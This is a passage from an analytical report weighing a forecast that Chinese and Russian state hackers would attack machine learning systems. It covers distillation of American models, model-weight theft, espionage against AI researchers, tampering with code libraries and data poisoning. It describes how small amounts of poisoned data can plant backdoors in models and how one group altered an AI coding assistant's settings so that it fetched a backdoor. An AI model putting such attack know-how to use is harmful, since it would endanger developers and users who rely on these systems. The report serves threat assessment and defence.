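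Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later threatened sanctions and listing on the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of organisations that American firms need a licence to supply. By mid-October the department had listed nobody for distillation, according to Zhou. It had added Zhipu to the list in January 2025 for helping China's military, and the company went on to release GLM-5.3, so a listing may not be much of a deterrent.

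Other measures, proposed or in force, affect the same companies but do not punish them for distillation. A defence bill before the Senate would bar the Pentagon from using models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and others, and any models distilled from those. A rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad.

### State hacking or commercial copying

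The American agencies wrote that the six companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying the government had told them to do it. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, which governments and courts often treat as a statement of the law, a state is responsible for a private company's actions if it instructed, directed or controlled them, but knowing about them is not enough.

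By July 2026 the Chinese government knew of the accusations, because American officials had made them in person. The Reuters review found that Beijing encourages distillation in general. In January eight government agencies published guidance supporting it as a way to bring cheaper AI into factories. The documents contained no instruction to distil American models. Some developers have also asked the industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins, which they would have had less need to do if they were following orders.

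Anthropic's findings contain two weak hints of a connection with the state. DeepSeek had Claude write harmless replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid such subjects. Any company that offers a chatbot in China has to satisfy the censors, so DeepSeek would have had reason to do this without secret instructions. Anthropic also found that Moonshot had passed questions from Kimi's users to Claude, including one about surveillance cameras that it linked to the People's Liberation Army. That suggests someone connected with the army used Kimi, but not that the army wanted an American company to see the question.

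Chinese law requires companies to assist the intelligence services, so the state could demand distilled data or the models trained on it. It would have little need to, because several of the companies publish their models' weights, which anyone can download, including Chinese and American intelligence services.

On the public evidence, this is commercial copying, not state hacking. Much of it is done through fraudulent accounts, and the Chinese government probably knows about it and has not stopped it. Nobody has accused the distillers of breaking into a developer's network, and no government or company has publicly said that an intelligence service ran the accounts. If officials had ordered or paid for a distillation campaign, the state would be responsible for it, even if the distillers only asked the model questions.

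## How well the hacking record predicts attacks on machine learning

Chinese hackers have been altering other people's software for more than a decade, and Russian hackers for almost as long. AI developers depend on the same clouds, login services and code libraries as the companies those hackers broke into, and AI has become much more valuable since 2021. These are good reasons to take Lohn's forecast seriously, but they support some parts of it better than others. The hackers' long record of stealing email makes it likely that they will steal an AI researcher's email, but it is much weaker evidence that they will poison a dataset.

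A government will probably try an attack if its hackers have the skill and can reach the target, its officials want the result, and no easier method would work as well. The last condition explains much of what hackers have and haven't done to AI so far.

### CrowdStrike's 58%

CrowdStrike (2026) attributed more than 58% of "state-sponsored targeted intrusions" against the technology sector between 1 April 2025 and 31 March 2026 to groups linked to China. TechInformed reported the exact shares as 58.5% for China, 22% for North Korea, 14.6% for Iran and 4.9% for Russia. The sector includes hardware, software, semiconductors, and IT services and consulting, so AI developers are only a small part of it.

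The total leaves out Famous Chollima, a North Korean group whose members use false identities to get remote jobs at technology companies. CrowdStrike excluded the group because its many cases would have skewed the results. It accounted for 47% of all state-sponsored "hands-on-keyboard" operations against the sector, in which a person directs the intrusion. A CrowdStrike podcast describes the 58% as a share of "interactive intrusions", another name for these operations. If the two percentages are comparable, including the group reduces China's share to about 31% (58.5% of the remaining 53%) and raises North Korea's to about 59%. Criminals carried out 65% of all hands-on operations against the sector, so China would account for no more than about 11% of them.

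CrowdStrike's summary doesn't give the number of intrusions. The four percentages match 24, 9, 6 and 2 cases out of 41, though larger totals would fit too. If the total was 41, one more Russian case would raise Russia's share by more than two percentage points.

None of the Chinese operations in the summary involved stealing AI. One group targeted mail systems in East and Southeast Asia that might carry government messages. Another sprayed passwords at more than 340 organisations, most of them American, and a third repeatedly exploited flaws at North American technology companies and kept its access. CrowdStrike says only that AI capabilities are "likely" a high-value target for China. eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* kept that qualification, but CrowdStrike's press release (2026) dropped it and claimed in its headline that China "steals AI capabilities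 it can't build".

Security companies gain from alarm because they sell protection, and this headline goes further than the published evidence. That justifies checking their claims but not dismissing them. US prosecutors brought charges over Cloud Hopper after two private companies had exposed it, and when Kaspersky found malicious code that ASUS had sent out, ASUS confirmed it. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately made its model write insecure code, although a finding of sabotage would have drawn more attention. In general, security companies have been more reliable about what hackers did than about why they did it.

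One of CrowdStrike's observations does support Lohn. The firm reports that China-linked groups break into technology companies partly to reach those companies' customers, which is the purpose of a supply chain attack.

### Theft of models

Chinese hackers have the skill to steal a model from an ordinary company, as criminals have already done. In the second quarter of 2026, an extortion gang took a proprietary AI model and AI research data from a health-care organisation, according to ITmedia, and another took source code, prompts and scripts from a company that generates media with AI. Frontier developers have much larger model files and guard them much more carefully, so these thefts don't show that anyone could steal a frontier model.

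The value of a stolen model also falls quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. A government that waits four months can download a model about as good for free. Sending out a compressed copy of a trillion-weight model at 1 megabit a second would take a thief 46 days. If it took another month to get the copy running, about six weeks of the lead would remain. An uncompressed copy would take 185 days, by which time a comparable open model would probably be available. At 100 megabits a second the thief would keep almost the whole lead, but the transfer would be easier to notice.

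This is a strong argument against stealing a model to sell it, but a weaker one against stealing it to spy. Six weeks with a better tool for finding software flaws could be very useful to an intelligence service, because access gained in that time can last for years. The four-month figure is also general, and the gap may be wider for particular skills such as hacking. Developers' unreleased models have a longer lead over open ones. An intruder who keeps access for a year or more, as the hackers did at F5, could also take each new model as it appears.

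Most people who want a frontier model's abilities have easier ways to get them than hacking its developer. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in February 2026 that breaking in was "no longer required" for many AI technologies, because a customer can try to clone selected abilities through an ordinary account. American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of doing this. Help Net Security reports that hackers who only want to use a model can buy stolen access from underground shops that Google calls "LLM Mixers".

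Hackers can also make do with open models. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026), an opinion article, cites a finding by the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their volume of attacks after turning to DeepSeek and other open models. The firm's chief analyst called DeepSeek "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails". A group satisfied with DeepSeek has less reason to risk a difficult break-in to steal a better model.

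If American developers succeed in blocking distillation, open models may fall further behind, which would give attackers more reason to steal weights. The most likely thief is still an intelligence service that wants to use a model's full abilities without the developer watching.

### Espionage against researchers

Spying on AI researchers meets every condition, because hackers can use the methods they have used on diplomats and engineers for years, the targets have public email addresses, and unpublished research is hard to get any other way. For part of its 26 months at a medical university, UNC6508 ran a mail rule whose search terms included AI.

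Interest also seems to have grown in the second quarter of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's summary of Google's findings for that period says the targets went "beyond AI labs and frontier AI companies". This implies that some attackers also targeted the labs, though the summary doesn't name any.

Access isn't much of an obstacle either. Lee describes a contractor group, which the FBI calls QTFY, that worked for a Nanjing company whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army. In September 2024 the group broke into laboratories belonging to the US Department of Energy, which owns some of the world's fastest supercomputers. Lee doesn't say that they took anything related to AI, but hackers who could break into those laboratories could presumably also break into a university's computer science department.

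Espionage is therefore the safest of the four predictions. Lohn deserves the least credit for it, though, because his brief was about tampering with shared resources and hardly discussed spying on the people who make them.

### Tampering with code

Chinese and Russian hackers have plenty of practice at altering software, and anyone can propose a change to an open-source library. AI is making the work easier. According to Google's February report, a Chinese group called UNC795 used Gemini several days a week and tried to build an AI tool for checking code for flaws. Google linked other activity to APT41, a group that US prosecutors charged in 2020 with altering software companies' code. That activity included asking Gemini to explain open-source hacking tools.

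In a September threat report, Anthropic (2026) wrote that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. If so, more people can carry out the kind of attack that Lohn expected from governments. It also becomes harder to argue, as many did about XZ Utils, that an attack took so much work that a state must have been behind it.

North Korea has come closer to fulfilling Lohn's forecast than China or Russia has. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* reports that a suspected North Korean group altered the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, so that it downloaded a backdoor when started. The group was attacking cryptocurrency platforms in the United States and Europe. CrowdStrike says another North Korean group compromised Axios, a JavaScript package with 100 million downloads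 a week. North Korea's hackers have to earn money for the government and can profit from almost any victim, whereas a spy would have no use for most of the victims of such a broad attack.

Chinese and Russian spies can also exploit mistakes already in the code, which is easier than spending two years earning a maintainer's trust. Lohn counted 34 flaws on TensorFlow's security page for 2020, compared with two for 2019. He also describes a flaw in the way some libraries shrink pictures before a model sees them. Researchers changed certain pixels in a photograph of Georgetown's campus so that it turned into a triceratops when the library reduced it to 299 pixels a side.

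Existing flaws are also becoming easier to exploit. Google counted 22 exploits in August 2026 for flaws that had no fix, up from an average of eight a month in 2025. Help Net Security reports that the AI system on the server with Russian comments worked out attacks from newly announced fixes without human help.

A planted backdoor still has advantages. Only its maker can use it, it can last until somebody finds it, and it can get into a well-guarded network that installs updates from a trusted supplier. That is how the SolarWinds hackers reached American government agencies. A spy might therefore plant a backdoor to get into an AI laboratory with few other weaknesses. It needn't be in a machine learning library, because the laboratory's programmers also use text editors, web browsers and network tools. An attack on one of those could do everything Lohn feared without touching the resources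 he listed.

### Poisoning data and models

The forecast is weakest for data poisoning. Researchers have shown that 250 documents can plant a simple backdoor in a model, but nobody has caught Chinese or Russian hackers using one. Someone who posts poisoned text on the web has little control over which models are trained on it or what they learn from it.

Other attackers have more control. Someone who trains a backdoored model can test it before uploading it, and someone who gets into a data contractor can choose the victim. Propagandists don't need much control, and neither do some saboteurs, as NotPetya showed.

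But each of these attackers usually has an easier method. A propagandist can get a false story into a chatbot's search results within days. A spy who has a developer's password can copy files at once, whereas a backdoor would have to survive training and then be triggered by the right input. A saboteur can delete the model. Poisoning makes most sense when the attacker wants a particular system to fail at a chosen moment and the failure to look like an accident. Military image recognition fits that description. Few people outside the armed forces would hear about such an attack, whether or not it succeeded.

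### Google's statement of February 2026

The best-known evidence against the forecast comes from Google, which wrote in its February report that during 2025 "we did not observe any direct attacks on frontier models" by the state-linked and propaganda groups it tracks. The report's summary and a short company post, *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI*, made a broader claim about state-linked hackers. They left out the year and said Google had seen no direct attacks on frontier models or "generative AI products."

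If Chinese or Russian groups had been attacking frontier models regularly in 2025, Google would probably have seen some of it, because it develops frontier models, rents computers to other developers, runs one of the world's largest email services, and owns Mandiant, a firm that companies call in after a break-in. Google had a commercial reason to reassure Gemini's customers but also one to frighten the customers of its security business, so its commercial interests alone don't show whether its account is biased.

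The wording doesn't rule out a good deal of hacking. An attack by a group Google hadn't identified wouldn't count, nor would the theft of a researcher's email, which isn't a direct attack on a model. UNC6508 was inside the medical university for most of 2025. Google also sees far less of OpenAI's network than of its own.

The February statement is also becoming dated. In a May 2026 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group called AI "a high-value target for attacks", though its main examples were criminal. Its September report described state groups' growing interest in AI research and models. Neither report withdrew the February statement or described a state stealing a frontier model, but the statement's evidence is about 2025 and does not show what was happening in late 2026.

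### How long hackers have stayed hidden

Hackers may have attacked machine learning systems without anyone finding out. Past cases give some idea of how long such an attack could stay secret. The times in the table run from the hackers' first known activity, or the first altered release, to the discovery or announcement.

| Case | Time hidden | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils | About five weeks | An engineer noticed slow logins |
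| SVR at Microsoft | Six or seven weeks | Microsoft detected the intruders |
| M.E.Doc (NotPetya) | Two to three months | The hackers released the worm |
| CCleaner | Six months | Cisco Talos warned Avast |
| ASUS | About seven months | Kaspersky found the altered updates |
| Notepad++ | Up to eight months | The developer announced it |
| SolarWinds | About 15 months | FireEye investigated a theft of its own tools |
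| F5 | 12 to 20 months | F5 learned of it; how is not public |
| Storm-0558 | One month in mailboxes; perhaps two years with the key | The State Department's alert |
| UNC6508 | Up to 26 months | Google traced the intrusion |
| Juniper | About three years | Juniper reviewed its code |

The median time for these cases to come to light was seven or eight months, depending on the figure used for Storm-0558, and all of them came to light within about three years. Lohn published his forecast five and a half years before December 2026. A similar campaign that began soon afterwards would therefore probably be public by now, but one that began in 2025 could easily still be secret.

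However, the table includes only operations that somebody discovered. The best-hidden ones are missing, so the true average must be longer, by an unknown amount. Discovery doesn't always lead to a prompt announcement either. F5 waited two months at the Justice Department's request, and OpenAI said nothing publicly about the intruder in its staff forum for more than a year. QTFY operated from May 2018 until June 2026, according to Lee, and the Justice Department announced the seizure of its web domains that August. The group may have spent far less than those eight years inside any one victim, but its history shows how long a contractor can operate before a government shuts it down.

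Luck also played a large part in some of these discoveries, notably those of the XZ Utils and SolarWinds backdoors.

How much a lack of known attacks proves depends on the kind of attack. Stealing weights means moving a very large file, and altering a library leaves a changed copy on thousands of computers, so both leave evidence. Poisoned data may leave no recognisable trace. The closest case to it in the table is Juniper's altered number, which stayed hidden the longest. Attacks run by AI agents may be easier to catch for now, because Google found that the software behind them "trade[s] stealth for velocity".

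### A worked estimate

A simple calculation shows how far silence should change a person's mind. Let p be the probability, before considering the silence, that China or Russia has a hidden campaign against machine learning systems. Let d be the chance that such a campaign would have become public by now. If there is no campaign, silence is certain. If there is one, the chance of silence is 1 − d. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of a campaign after hearing nothing:

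P(campaign | silence) = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If someone starts with a 50% estimate that a campaign took place and thinks it would have had a 30% chance of exposure, five and a half years without a confirmed case would lower that estimate by only nine percentage points, to 0.5 × 0.7 / (1 − 0.15) = 0.35 / 0.85, or about 41%.

| Chance of exposure by now | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
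|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 47% | 78% |
| 30% | 15% | 41% | 74% |
| 60% | 9% | 29% | 62% |
| 90% | 2% | 9% | 29% |

These numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured p or d. The top row may fit poisoned data, which hardly anyone can detect. The 60% row seems more reasonable for a tampered library that thousands of companies have used for several years.

The estimate depends heavily on whether the 30% chance of exposure covers the whole period or a single year. If a campaign had run for five years with an independent 30% chance of exposure each year, its chance of staying secret would be 0.7⁵, or about 17%, and the estimate would fall from 50% to 14%. The result is the same for five separate campaigns, each with a 30% chance of exposure. The lack of exposed campaigns is therefore much stronger evidence against a large, long-running effort than against one careful operation.

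The calculation also assumes that the record contains no evidence at all of a state campaign, which isn't quite true. Nobody has identified the people behind the XZ Utils backdoor or the Ultralytics attack. If any of them turned out to work for a state, the campaign would already have been public but unattributed.

### China and Russia compared

Lohn names Chinese and Russian hackers together, but their records lead to different predictions. Theft and espionage are the attacks to expect from China. Its hackers have concentrated on collecting information and technology, have altered software mainly to get into a few chosen companies, and have repeatedly targeted login systems. China also has AI companies that could use what the hackers stole.

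China may also have ways to tamper with AI resources without breaking in. Lohn points out that Beijing supports rivals to GitHub and is trying to control more of the world's telecommunications networks through its Belt and Road building programme and 5G equipment. He thinks controlling those networks could let it alter data passing through them. Russia has no comparable position in code hosting or telecommunications.

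Russia's most distinctive operations have been sabotage and propaganda. NotPetya and the Pravda network both spread widely with little control over who received them, much as a poisoned public dataset would. Russia's hackers are also busy with the war. In May 2026 Google described Russia-linked attacks on ordinary Ukrainian organisations with malware called CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM. The malware's makers had used AI to disguise it by adding harmless-looking code. LONGSTREAM, for example, checked the computer's daylight-saving setting in 32 places for no practical purpose.

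Russia also has the skill for subtler work. The SVR carried out the SolarWinds operation, one of the most careful in the record, and later got into Microsoft's source code. Russia's 4.9% share in CrowdStrike's figures may represent only two intrusions, and a service that is good at hiding will be under-counted. If the SVR attacked an AI company, its history suggests it would be looking for a way into the governments that use the company's products.

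### American hacking and Lohn's proposal

China says it is a victim of the same methods. Its embassy in Washington responded to CrowdStrike's report by telling Reuters that China opposes hacking and rejects "vilification and smears under the pretext of cybersecurity". Chinese agencies have also made detailed accusations against the NSA. In 2022 they accused it of breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does aerospace and military research, and in 2025 the Ministry of State Security said it had attacked the centre that keeps China's standard time.

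China's national cyber response centre made an accusation closer to Lohn's subject in December 2024. It said that a suspected American intelligence agency had taken over a software update server at a materials research institute and used trusted updates to infect more than 270 computers. In January 2025 Chinese state media also said that a wave of attacks on DeepSeek had come from American internet addresses, though an address shows only the last place the traffic passed through.

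Outsiders can't confirm most of these claims, and Beijing has as much reason to exaggerate as Washington. But some of the evidence against the United States comes from its own documents, which Edward Snowden leaked. In 2014 the New York Times and Der Spiegel used them to report that the NSA had broken into Huawei's servers, and Der Spiegel said the agency had obtained source code. The leaked documents also suggested that the NSA had designed the weak generator in Juniper's firewalls. The record therefore predicts attacks by capable intelligence services in general, and Chinese AI developers have reason to worry about American attacks.

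Lohn recommended that the United States start an international discussion about which machine learning resources should be off-limits. He suggested beginning with the datasets and models for self-driving cars, because sabotaging them would mostly endanger civilians and many governments would want them protected. He thought an agreement might deter some attackers and would help justify a forceful response to the others. He also urged Washington to avoid "aggressions" that would drive rival countries away from shared platforms such as GitHub, since the United States benefits from running them.

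Governments have already made similar promises. In 2015 a UN group that included China, Russia and the United States agreed that states should take reasonable steps to protect the supply chain for digital products and try to prevent harmful hidden functions in them. A later group that also included all three countries reaffirmed this in 2021. The NotPetya and SolarWinds attacks both happened between the two agreements. Also in 2015, China and the United States promised not to hack to steal trade secrets for their companies, but American prosecutors later charged the Cloud Hopper hackers with thefts that continued after that promise.

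A ban on poisoning would be even harder to enforce, because a government that broke it might never be caught. Lohn's narrower proposal has a better chance than a general promise, because no intelligence service needs to make civilian cars crash, so governments would lose nothing by giving up that kind of attack. For the same reason, the proposal would protect the resources that spies are least likely to attack. A ban on stealing weights or reading researchers' email would require each government to give up something it values, and neither Washington nor Beijing has shown any sign of doing that.
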